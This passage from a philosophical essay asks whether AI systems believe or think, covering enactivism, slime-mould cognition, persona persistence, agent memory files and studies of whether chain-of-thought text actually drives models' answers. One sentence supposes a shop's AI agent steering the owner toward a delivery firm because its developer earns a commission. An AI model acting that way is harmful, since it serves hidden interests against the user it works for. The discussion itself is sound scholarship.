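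The patchwork is a more serious problem, and there is recent evidence for it. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training can have broader effects, though. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a very different test. But training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores without improving the results of separate audits.

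These findings are about character, which has more to do with what a system wants than with what it believes. Interpretationists connect the two, because they hold that we work out beliefs and desires together from what someone does. If the robot fetches the pills for one doctor but not for another, we cannot immediately tell whether it has lost track of the drawer or does not want to help. Within a single task, though, the goal is usually clear enough for us to work out the beliefs. If a robot has to deliver pills to twelve patients and returns to the second drawer each time, we can be nearly certain that it believes the pills are there.

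On a behavioural account, there is now a good case that agents have beliefs while they carry out a task. Goldstein and Levinstein's verdict of "inconclusive" applies better to lasting beliefs and to desires. The case is weaker on a representationalist account, because researchers have mostly used truth probes to examine single sentences about familiar facts, not what an agent relies on halfway through a long task. On either account, the ward's chatbot has a weaker claim to belief than the robot. If the nurse starts a new conversation tomorrow and asks where the pills are, the chatbot won't have that information unless somebody has saved a note.

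## Does thinking require a living body?

If the pills on the ward run out, a patient may die, but nothing bad will happen to the robot. Some philosophers and biologists think the robot therefore isn't thinking, however well it finds the drawer. They hold that cognition is part of how living things keep themselves alive, and that nothing can matter to a system that doesn't have to keep itself going.

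The best-known version of this view is the enactivism that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in 1991. It is older than Hutto and Myin's radical enactivism and focuses more on what living things have in common than on whether minds have content.

### Autonomy and sense-making

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as a network of chemical processes that keeps producing its own parts, including the membrane around it. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production. As Damiano, Fleres and colleagues (2026), in *Wetware network-based AI*, recount, Varela later extended the idea to any system that defines and maintains its own identity. Enactivists call such a system autonomous. (An engineer who calls a car autonomous means only that nobody is driving it.)

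An autonomous system engages in sense-making when it responds to events according to what they mean for its own continued existence. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, so sugar is good for it and a chemical that damages its membrane is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. Sugar is food only for something that can live on it, so its chemistry alone doesn't make it food.

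This lets enactivists exclude thermostats, which they could not do with coupling alone. Twenty degrees is the right temperature for a room only because somebody set the dial, and the thermostat will last just as well if the room is cold. A candle flame is harder to exclude because it keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air. But a flame does nothing different when it is about to go out, so enactivists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo also require a system to adjust its behaviour when its survival is at risk.

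It is less clear why we should call this cognition. Regulating blood sugar helps keep a person alive, but it isn't thinking. People also do things that threaten their survival, such as going on hunger strike, and these can take a lot of thought.

Barandiaran and Almendros respond to the hunger striker example by suggesting that a person's habits, plans and commitments form a second self-sustaining network, because acting on a habit strengthens it. A philosopher works hard to write a good paper because being a philosopher is part of who they are, not because their survival depends on it. This makes the view much more plausible for human beings, but it weakens the view's connection with life, because the standards now come from a person's habits instead of their metabolism.

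### A slime mould in a maze

Biologists who study minimal or "basal" cognition start from what simple organisms can do. *The cognitive cell* applies a definition from comparative psychology to bacteria. On this definition, cognition consists of the mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, list the main capacities that researchers look for, including memory, learning, decision-making, anticipation and valence (treating things as good or bad). Some researchers find such capacities in plants too. For example, *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes climbing plants that prepare to grasp a support before they touch it.

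The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that has many nuclei and can spread over several square metres. It consists largely of a network of tubes. According to *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*, the tube walls contract about every two minutes, which pushes fluid back and forth and carries food and chemical signals around the cell. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a slime mould fill a maze and put food at two exits. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* reports that the cell withdrew from the dead ends and detours until it occupied only the shortest path between the exits.

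The slime mould was already in all of the routes, so it did not have to consider them one at a time, as a person with a map would. Tubes that carry more fluid tend to thicken while the others shrink. A similar process lets the slime mould keep a record of where it has found food. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime mould, describes how tubes near food release a substance that softens tube walls, so these tubes thicken at the expense of others. The thick tubes remain and affect what the cell does when it finds new food in the same direction.

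The review counts this as memory, which it defines as the means by which information is stored and retrieved, and notes that computers have memory by this definition. So anyone who uses the definition to show that slime moulds remember can't deny that machines do on the grounds that machines aren't alive.

Broad definitions of learning have a similar problem. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning as a change in a system's internal state in response to a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in behaviour when the system meets the same stimulus again. Tanning seems to fit this definition, since tanned skin burns less easily the next time it is in the sun. To exclude it, we would need a reason why tanning is not behaviour that still allows the slow growth of a plant or a slime mould to count.

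Sceptics reply that adaptive behaviour is not yet cognition. According to Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, Loy and colleagues argue that there is no irrefutable evidence that "learning" in organisms without neurons is even remotely like what cognitive scientists study under that name. Carrie Figdor adds that using the same mathematical model for both doesn't show that they are alike, because the model leaves out how the two are related in evolution and in our concepts. For instance, *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) models habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus, in the slime mould. Such a model could describe the slime mould perfectly without showing whether the mould's habituation is the same kind of thing as a person's getting used to a ticking clock.

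Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims think evolutionary research could help. Researchers have found that the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body from head to tail have counterparts in many other groups of animals, although the biologist Ernst Mayr had once written that it was futile to look for shared genes except in very close relatives. They made such discoveries without first agreeing on a definition of development, and cognition researchers might likewise find mechanisms that we share with much simpler organisms. This is a good reason to do the research, but a shared mechanism need not do the same job in both organisms, just as a bat's wing and a human hand have a common origin but different uses.

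Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, shares the worry that very broad definitions make cognition trivial. Nejad Kourki prefers the term "coordination" for the way an organism regulates its parts and its behaviour as a whole in response to signals, and suggests keeping "cognition" for relatively fast and reversible kinds of coordination. This would separate a nerve impulse from the growth of a root. The distinction is useful for biologists, but speed seems an odd thing for thinking to depend on, since we would still say that a creature was thinking if it took a week to work out that 17 times 6 is 102.

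### Living systems as the subject of cognitive science

Keijzer (2020), in *Demarcating cognition*, thinks that researchers will not settle such disputes while they rely on their intuitions about what has a mind. He contrasts cognition with continental drift. Many scientists at first found it absurd that continents could move, but everyone agreed on what the continents were, so evidence eventually changed people's minds. Cognitive scientists have no such agreed material to study. In the Turing test, for example, a person judges from a machine's answers whether it thinks, regardless of what the machine is made of.

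Keijzer proposes that cognitive scientists take living systems as their subject matter. Humans are the clearest case of cognition, and they are living bodies whose cells work much like those of other organisms. "Mind" could keep its everyday meaning, while "cognition" would become a technical term whose meaning changes as scientists learn more. Ramsey also wanted to define cognitive science by what it studies, but he started from our everyday picture of the mind, which Keijzer wants to set aside.

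Keijzer coins the word "cobolism" for what he thinks cognitive scientists should look at in an organism. An organism's cobolism is everything that maintains the conditions its metabolism needs, such as a cell wall, a nervous system, the structure of a leaf or the capture of prey. He uses the term to mark out the area in which scientists should develop a definition of cognition, not as the definition itself.

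The proposal draws attention to cases psychologists would probably have ignored. Michael Levin's group changed the pattern of electrical charge across the cell membranes of flatworms. When the researchers cut these worms in half, the pieces could grow into two-headed worms, and did so again after further cuts until the researchers reversed the change. Something in the worm evidently stores the shape its body is to take. But Keijzer gives us a subject of study without a criterion for cognition. A nervous system and a leaf both belong to an organism's cobolism, and we can't tell from this which of them, if either, is cognitive.

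Scientists who studied only living things could also never discover that cognition doesn't require life. Keijzer avoids this problem by neither including nor excluding AI for the time being. He is wary of including it because people design AI systems to satisfy human judgements about intelligence, and because these systems share at most an organism's broad organisation and none of its fine chemical detail. These are reasons to be careful about drawing conclusions from machines, but they don't show that machines lack cognition.

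### What language models lack

Barandiaran and Almendros do give a verdict on language models. They argue that an agent must meet three conditions, all of which the bacterium meets:

1. Individuality: it produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
2. Normativity: this activity gives it standards of its own, by which things can go well or badly for it.
3. Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of what it does, and regulates its dealings with its surroundings by those standards.

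A language model fails the condition of individuality because people build it and keep it running, and nothing it computes helps keep it in existence. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the network, the text passing through it or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. The model fails the condition of normativity because its developers choose the measure of error that shapes it in training. The model also isn't the source of what it does, because it waits for a prompt and then responds. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that an AI agent partly meets this last condition, since it writes much of the text it then responds to.

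AI agents now run the programs they write, and find and correct errors without anyone asking. Barandiaran and Almendros are therefore out of date when they say, as evidence that models have no standards of their own, that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. But their main argument is about where the standard comes from, and it still holds, since a crash counts as a failure because somebody wanted a program that works.

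One might object that the bacterium didn't choose its standards either, since it got them from evolution. Enactivists can answer that the bacterium now upholds them by its own activity, and will die if it fails. A language model's weights stay on a disk whether its answers are right or wrong. This difference is real, but it is not obvious that thinking depends on it. Patients in intensive care may rely on machines to feed them and keep them breathing, and still worry about tomorrow. Their cells continue to maintain themselves, so this doesn't refute the enactivists. But how well these patients think does not seem to depend on how much their own bodies do to keep them alive.

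Barandiaran and Almendros also accept that their verdict depends on a theory. They say that if having a mind is a matter of drawing inferences from representations, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. So their analysis shows what enactivism implies about language models, but we need some other reason to accept enactivism.

They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which produces text structured like purposeful speech but has no purposes. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, reach the same conclusion about more recent systems, including agents that manage people's calendars or prepare their presentations.

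### Talking with nothing at stake

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argue that language is something people do together, and that those who credit models with mastering a language mistake it for a complete thing that data could capture. They hold that human language has three features that language models lack. It is embodied, because people speak with gestures, tone and timing as well as words. It is participatory, because speakers work out what they mean together as they talk. And it is precarious, because a conversation can go wrong and the people in it have something to lose.

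Their main example is "algospeak", the substitute words people use to keep software from removing their posts, such as "unalive" for "kill". People who write about suicide online may lose their audience, or the help they hoped for, if the software removes their posts. A language model can learn to use "unalive" correctly, but it has no such reason to use it.

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, replies that he knows of nobody who thinks models have captured all of a language or all the data about it. This seems right, and people also learn their languages from incomplete samples. But the argument from precariousness doesn't depend on what anyone believes about data.

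Cuffari and colleagues compare a chatbot with a friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time. The friend may get bored, start to worry or gently disagree, while the chatbot can keep the same tone for as long as the user likes. It may contradict someone who says the Earth is flat, or refuse to discuss a subject, but not because it has tensions of its own to deal with. Cuffari and colleagues call what happens in such conversations "susceptive sense-making", in which the person does more of the meaning-making than they would with another human being.

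This describes a real difference between friends and chatbots. But people also understand plenty of sentences, such as the instructions for a board game, when they have nothing to lose. So the claim must be that people understand language because things matter to them in their lives as a whole, and that claim again depends on the enactivist account of autonomy.

### The dilemma for enactivists

For decades, the failures of computers seemed to support that account. Programs could play chess but couldn't hold an ordinary conversation, because they lacked the common sense to tell what was relevant. Enactivists explained this by arguing that everything resembles everything else in countless ways, and that an organism's goals and needs determine which resemblances matter (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026, *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*). On this view, a machine without needs would have no way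 to tell which ones matter.

Language models now hold ordinary conversations very well. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that enactivists must therefore accept either that language models make sense of things without a living body or that using language well does not require sense-making. The paper responds to Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, who maintained in 2024 that no AI system comes close to grasping relevance. It recommends the first option, accepting models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological form of embodiment. The second, it argues, would threaten the claim that human cognition is bound up with lived experience.

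That threat seems exaggerated. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but this doesn't show that birds could fly without flapping theirs. Similarly, people might use language by drawing on their lives and needs while machines do it differently. Enactivists would only have to give up the claim that nothing could use language well without sense-making.

They would still need to explain how machines manage it. Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* offers an explanation similar to Floridi and colleagues' account of how models get round the grounding problem. Durt distinguishes context, the wider human use of language in which a text has its meaning, from co-text, the words around it. Models work only with co-text, but people produced that text while making sense of things, so its patterns can largely make up for the missing context. Similarly, someone crossing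 a moor can avoid the bogs without knowing where they are by following a path worn by walkers who knew.

Durt's explanation works best when a model's task resembles things that people have written about. It works less well for programs that learn by trial and error, some of which have become better than any human at Go or discovered new mathematical algorithms. These programs had no established human patterns to follow, although people chose their goals.

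Enactivists can therefore escape the dilemma, but like Adams and Aizawa, they can no longer cite machines' failures as evidence. They have to show in some other way that what a competent machine lacks is part of thinking.

### Bodies, senses and self-maintenance

People who say that AI lacks a body may mean that it has no physical form, that its actions don't change what it senses, or that it doesn't maintain itself. These are different claims, since a statue has a physical form but does nothing with it, and a robot can move around and sense the results without maintaining itself.

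| System | Physical body of its own | Acts and senses the results | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model answering a question | No | No | No |
| Multimodal model looking at a picture | No | No | No |
| Software agent | No | Yes, but with files and programs | No |
| Typical robot | Yes | Yes | At most, it recharges its battery |
| Robot that regulates its internal states | Yes | Yes | Partly, but it doesn't make its own parts |
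| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A multimodal model takes in images or sound as well as text. Barandiaran and Almendros say this only turns the library into a media library, because the model still can't explore the world, for example by walking round an object to see the back of it.

Rafiee and Sutton use an example from Goddu, Noë and Thompson to explain why acting matters. A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict that red will follow yellow. If the lights break down, it has no other way to respond, whereas a system that has learned by acting can try to find out what is wrong. This is a fair criticism of a model that has only watched videos, but not of a software agent, which can change a broken program one line at a time and see what happens.

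In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment, which is interacting with the world, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring and regulating one's own internal states, as people do when they get hungry or hot. Most research on embodied AI concerns the external kind. Kadambi and colleagues think models will also need the internal kind to understand people and get along with them.

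Some of Kadambi and colleagues' evidence comes from pictures in which a few dots mark the positions of a person's limbs. People see a human figure at once, but one model, shown a slightly rotated picture, answered that the dots looked like a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better on such pictures than Gemini 2.0, even though neither model had a body. Rotation could still lead to mistakes in the newer model, but the models' mistakes are weak evidence that a machine needs a body to recognise a human figure.

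The ward's robot has external embodiment, since it moves, looks and opens drawers. It might also return to its charger when its battery runs low, as many robot vacuum cleaners do, but this falls short of the way living things maintain themselves. A bacterium turns its food into new parts of itself, whereas a robot can't turn electricity into a new wheel. Needing electricity is no objection in itself, because living things also depend on outside supplies. Kadambi and colleagues mention robots and learning programs that keep internal quantities within limits, somewhat as the body regulates its temperature. These come closer to self-maintenance, but they don't build themselves either.

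Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards, brings AI closer to enactivism in another way. Sutton, a pioneer of the method, and Rafiee say that it lets a system judge its behaviour by the long-term results, not just by how close it currently is to a target. Designers still decide what to reward. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. It might mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills up to date. They also leave open whether a software agent's tools could count as a body.

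Damiano and colleagues want to build autonomous systems from networks of nonliving chemicals. Nobody has yet built such a system with a mind, but their research plan shows that enactivists don't have to insist on biology. If self-maintenance is what matters, a system made in a laboratory could have it.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a machine can be intelligent without having a body or being alive. They argue that it does need grounding, by which they mean a consistent connection between its symbols and something outside them. They define intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict and to learn from experience, and understanding cause and effect.

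Ma and Narayanan argue that prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone. The other three abilities do need it. A system has to tell better states of its surroundings from worse ones, act, and see what changes, but those surroundings can be digital. They imagine an agent on the internet that has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It sells small pieces of programming work, compares what each kind earns, and does more of the best-paid kind. A human helper passes identity checks and transfers money when asked, but contributes no ideas.

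Enactivists would say that this agent has no motivation of its own, because a person told it to make money. Ma and Narayanan anticipate this objection and argue that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a complicated environment, and that other goals could be equally demanding. They also say an algorithm could be intelligent without caring about anything, if it achieved its goals effectively.

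Survival differs from other goals in that an organism that fails at it can't try again, as an agent that fails to make money can. This explains why survival matters so much to organisms, but not why a system that doesn't have to keep itself alive couldn't work out how to earn money, which looks like thinking. But Ma and Narayanan's conclusion follows partly from their definition, which requires a goal but doesn't require that anything matter to whoever has it. An enactivist would reject the definition for that reason.

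Suppose that doctors gradually replaced Inga's body with one that needed no food and could never break down. She would no longer have to do anything to keep existing, but it is hard to believe that she would forget where the museum is or lose interest in the exhibition. Barandiaran and Almendros could say that her habits and plans would still sustain one another. But then she needs a self-sustaining network of habits to think, and a machine might have one without being alive. Today's language models seem to lack such a network, because using them normally leaves their weights unchanged. An AI agent could maintain habits from one day to the next only through something outside the model, such as a file of notes.

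## Where does an AI agent's mind end?

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to arrange deliveries. On Monday a customer tells the agent that she has moved to 12 Mill Lane, and it writes the address in a file. On Thursday the owner starts a new session and asks the agent to send the customer a sofa. The agent reads the file and books a van to Mill Lane. If the agent has beliefs, did it believe on Wednesday that she lived there?

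That depends on what we mean by the agent. On Wednesday, between Monday's conversation and Thursday's, only the file changed. The trained network was the same as the week before. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps track of the task. An engineer might therefore count the file as part of the agent, but that doesn't make it part of a mind.

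### Model, machine or conversation

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), asks what people are talking to when they use a chatbot. He avoids the dispute over whether chatbots really believe anything by speaking of quasi-beliefs, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Congdon, in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), quotes Chalmers's admission that it takes little to have quasi-beliefs, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some.

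*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists what Chalmers looks for in a candidate. It should be what actually processes the messages and produces the replies. It should also last through a conversation, be fairly coherent, have the quasi-beliefs it appears to have, and form a single system.

The model itself, the mathematical function that the weights define, does badly by these standards. It is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different conversations. A particular computer running the model does change, but companies often move a conversation between computers, and one computer can handle many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore considers the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which computers run it. But a company may also switch to a different model halfway through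 the conversation, and he thinks the user is still talking to the same thing. He settles on the thread, a series of processing steps in which each takes over the conversation's history from the one before.

On this view, the shop dealt with two different threads, unless the harness fed Monday's conversation into Thursday's. Thursday's thread read a note that Monday's thread had written, as a night nurse reads the day nurse's notes. If a shared note were enough to make two threads one agent, all the agents that read the same customer database would be one agent.

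Jonathan Birch doubts that an AI's mind lasts even through a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report his view that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, which he considers too little. They reply that the model also stores lists of numbers for every token it has processed and uses them later. In a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, a prediction made after 100 tokens draws on them through 64,000 separate links. Some links of this kind carry something like an intention, such as Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit".

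A different model can't use these stored numbers, so it has to process the transcript from the beginning, and it might plan a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models contains two minds, one after the other, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. However, companies usually recompute the numbers even when they move a conversation to another computer running the same model. The new numbers are almost identical, so Beckmann and Butlin argue that the same mind continues. Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights must then have contained everything needed to produce them.

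They also propose two candidates based on personas, the fairly stable characters that a model adopts. In a small experiment, they started from a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to talk as if it were conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". After they altered the numbers it had stored for its own earlier words, it called itself a language model every time. So a persona can persist through these stored numbers. A mind might be the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, or the mechanisms that produce that persona in every conversation. If it is the mechanisms, the same helpful assistant dealt with the customer on Monday and the owner on Thursday, but it had no record of the address on Wednesday.

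The agent's statements about itself won't settle where its mind ends. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's description of itself from the commitments that guide its behaviour and from the underlying memory slots and settings. On Thursday the agent might say "She told me on Monday" only because people talk about their notes that way. If anything believed on Wednesday that the customer lived in Mill Lane, that believer must have included the file.

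### Three tests for the file

The criteria for extended cognition give different verdicts on the parts of the shop's agent.

| Part | Clark and Chalmers's conditions | Mutual manipulability | Nonderived content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note of the address | Met if the agent reliably consults it and acts on it | Met for keeping track of the customer, but not for looking up her address | No |
| Saved activations | Same as for the note | Same as for the note | Perhaps |
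| Written reasoning | Trust is greater on hard problems | Clearest on hard problems | No |
| Tool that books vans | Not met, since it stores nothing the agent relies on later | Met for arranging the delivery | No |

Clark and Chalmers's main conditions were regular use, easy access and automatic trust. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turn easy access into a calculation. Suppose an agent may spend at most a fraction β of its time on memory, each step of reasoning takes r seconds, and each look-up takes c seconds. The number of look-ups it can afford per step is:

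f = (β/(1 − β)) × (r/c)

If β is 0.1 and r is one second, the agent can make about 950 look-ups per step in a store in the same program, where each takes about 0.117 milliseconds. A look-up over a network takes 312 milliseconds, which allows about 0.36 look-ups per step, so the agent can't check that store at every step. Khan and Lipizzi say the fast store could be part of the agent's working memory. They class Otto's notebook as long-term memory because it takes seconds to consult. The address file belongs in the same class, since the agent needs it only once per delivery.

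Easy access isn't enough if the agent doesn't use it. In one of their experiments, agents planning a trip saved up to 17 items but read their store only once per run. In the basic version, every fact they failed to recall was in the store, but that single reading hadn't retrieved it. *The Library Theorem* (2026) likewise requires an agent to consult its store instead of relying on information already in the model. The shop's agent will meet this condition if the harness inserts the customer's record before every booking. If the model decides when to look, it may skip the record and send the van to an address from an old order.

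If the agent reliably consults the file, the conditions support saying that it believed on Wednesday that she lived in Mill Lane. Nothing was running that day, but Inga also keeps her beliefs while she sleeps. Whether the agent had the belief depends on what it would have done if the owner had asked for a delivery.

To pass the mutual manipulability test, the file and the agent's activity have to affect each other. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a loop with two equations, which we can simplify by leaving out rewards:

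aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

At each step, an agent's action depends on its input, its goals and what it reads from its memory. The memory's next state depends on its current state, the input, the action and the action's observed result. Suppose the memory is a file holding a customer's address. If someone changes the address in the file, the delivery van goes elsewhere, and if the customer reports another move, the file changes. So the file passes the test of two-way influence if the activity is keeping track of where she lives throughout the week. If the activity is only Thursday's look-up, the file affects the agent but need not change, as with Otto's notebook.

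The van-booking tool also passes the test for arranging the delivery, but people's arms passed it for copying blocks too. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which a learning program's surroundings served as its memory, although the program hadn't set out to leave itself any records. If serving that function is enough, a half-filled order form might also be part of the shop agent's memory.

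The note fails Adams and Aizawa's test because "12 Mill Lane" has its meaning by convention. The harness could instead save the numbers that the model computed while reading the customer's message and load them again on Thursday. No convention gives those numbers a meaning, so if they had content of their own on Monday, the copy on disk may still have had it on Wednesday. Under the test, the saved numbers could then be part of a thought but the written note could not, even though the van would go to the same house either way.

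### Is written reasoning part of the process?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model processes this text as it continues writing, so the text could work like a scratchpad, or it could describe work that the activations have already done. The question clearly affects what the model writes. To find out whether the text also affects the answer, researchers edit the text and check whether the answer changes.

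Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had solved correctly. They altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model then gave wrong answers to 3.9 per cent of school maths problems, 22.3 per cent of general knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent of hard reasoning problems. The difficulty of the problem mattered far more than the kind of error. When they altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5 per cent of the answers were wrong. A model trained specifically for reasoning followed the errors less often.

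Wrong answers on hard problems can have other causes, but the continuations that ended in a wrong answer also tended to repeat more of the altered material. So on hard problems, the text seems to be part of the process that produces the answer. Easy problems provide weaker evidence. A person adding up a short bill on paper may ignore a written mistake because they already know the total, but still need the paper for a long bill.

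*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model settles on its answer. The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and made it answer, keeping only cases in which writing out the reasoning had helped. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In one model this came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the text, and in another 43 to 68 per cent. The researchers then altered a fifth of the numbers in the second model's reasoning on competition maths. The answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs when the altered numbers came before the jump, and in 95 per cent when they came after it. Much of the text after the jump was about checking the answer, but it had little effect on it.

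Other researchers have found similar redundancy. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models produced 41 to 52 per cent of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, including one with 671 billion parameters. On questions that mostly required recall, they could often predict the final answer from the models' activations early in the reasoning, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, their predictions began near chance and improved as the models wrote.

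Garcia (2026) demonstrated a weakness in these tests in *The Last Word Often Wins*, using worked solutions that ended in a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of a solution reduced a small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. Without the final line, the same corruption reduced it by only 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters usually gave that wrong answer too, but one with 32 billion did so only about 1 per cent of the time. Scalena and colleagues' result may have the same problem, since the sentence that settles the answer may be the one that states it.

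The same caution applies to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026). It describes ten problems that two versions of a model solved correctly without written reasoning. When given a complete but flawed line of reasoning, both versions repeated its wrong answer on all ten. Written text can therefore override the answer a model would otherwise give, though perhaps only because the wrong answer is easy to find in the text.

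Researchers can also test models without letting them write out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answering immediately, got about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes right. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applied many of the same tests to GPT-5.5's successor.

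| Test without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

So a model can now do in its activations much of what an earlier model could do only in writing, though sudoku is still hard. GPT-6 Astra's score on the maths problems also rose by about 12 percentage points when researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model more steps in which to compute. Part of the benefit of a written chain of thought may therefore come from its length. To show that the content of the text is part of the process, researchers have to change the text and find that the answer changes to match.

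When the shop's agent looks up one address, the text it writes is probably mostly commentary. If it has to fit twenty deliveries into one morning, the text is more likely to be part of its planning. The boundary of the agent's thinking would then vary with the task, as it seems to for people who count on their fingers only when a sum is hard. Adams and Aizawa could still call the text a tool in both cases, because it is in English.

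### A person who relies on a chatbot

Now suppose the shop's owner stops remembering customers' addresses and always asks the agent. Clark discussed cases like this in 2025. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that generative AI can in principle be part of an extended mind, and he recommended "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that keep such help from damaging a person's own thinking.

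*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that Otto trusts his notebook automatically, whereas nobody should trust a language model that way. On this argument, someone who uses a chatbot well is only consulting it. The paper prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of an "AI extender", which doesn't require automatic trust. It warns that because an extender can adapt to its user, it may manipulate the user, make them dependent or weaken their abilities.

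Clark and Chalmers's condition concerns what Otto does, whether or not it is wise, so the objection has the odd consequence that only a gullible user's mind would extend into the chatbot, because a careful user questions its answers. But people also question their own memories, for example when they go back to check that they locked the door, and those memories are still theirs. A better condition would require trust by default, which a careful user can have on subjects where the chatbot has proved reliable.

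A chatbot's errors don't exclude it from being part of a person's mind. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) treats some delusions that people develop with chatbots as distributed between the person and the machine. A false memory is still part of someone's mind, so a chatbot's false answer might be too.

A more serious difficulty is that most of what a chatbot says is new to the user. An owner who gave the agent a customer's address last week and asks for it today is in much the same position as Otto. If the customer gave the agent the address and the owner has never seen it, the case is more like Rupert's example of directory enquiries. Few people would say the owner already believed that the customer lived in Mill Lane, so past acceptance seems to matter here too.

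In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) holds that a language model takes part in human thinking through conversation, and that it changes people's purposes as well as helping them carry out existing ones. Noller calls this an extension relation, in which the model is part of human thought and action rather than an outside influence on them. But advertising also changes what people want, and we don't usually count it as part of their minds. Noller's description is plausible, but it would also fit a chatbot that was only a strong influence.

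Noller also discusses critics who think theories of extended cognition are too optimistic. Jan Slaby writes of "mind invasion", in which technology shapes people's feelings and habits against their earlier inclinations. Haraldsen points out that many digital systems serve a company's interests, which may conflict with the user's. Otto's notebook doesn't serve a company's interests. If the shop's agent recommended a particular delivery firm because its developer earned a commission, the owner would have good reason to stop trusting it.

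That is a reason to be careful about what we let into our thinking, but it doesn't show that a system with other aims can't be part of it. Clark and Chalmers allowed in 1998 that one person's mental states might be partly made up of another's, and people have aims of their own. If the agent has beliefs too, the note about Mill Lane could be part of both its memory and the owner's, just as a couple can rely on one diary.
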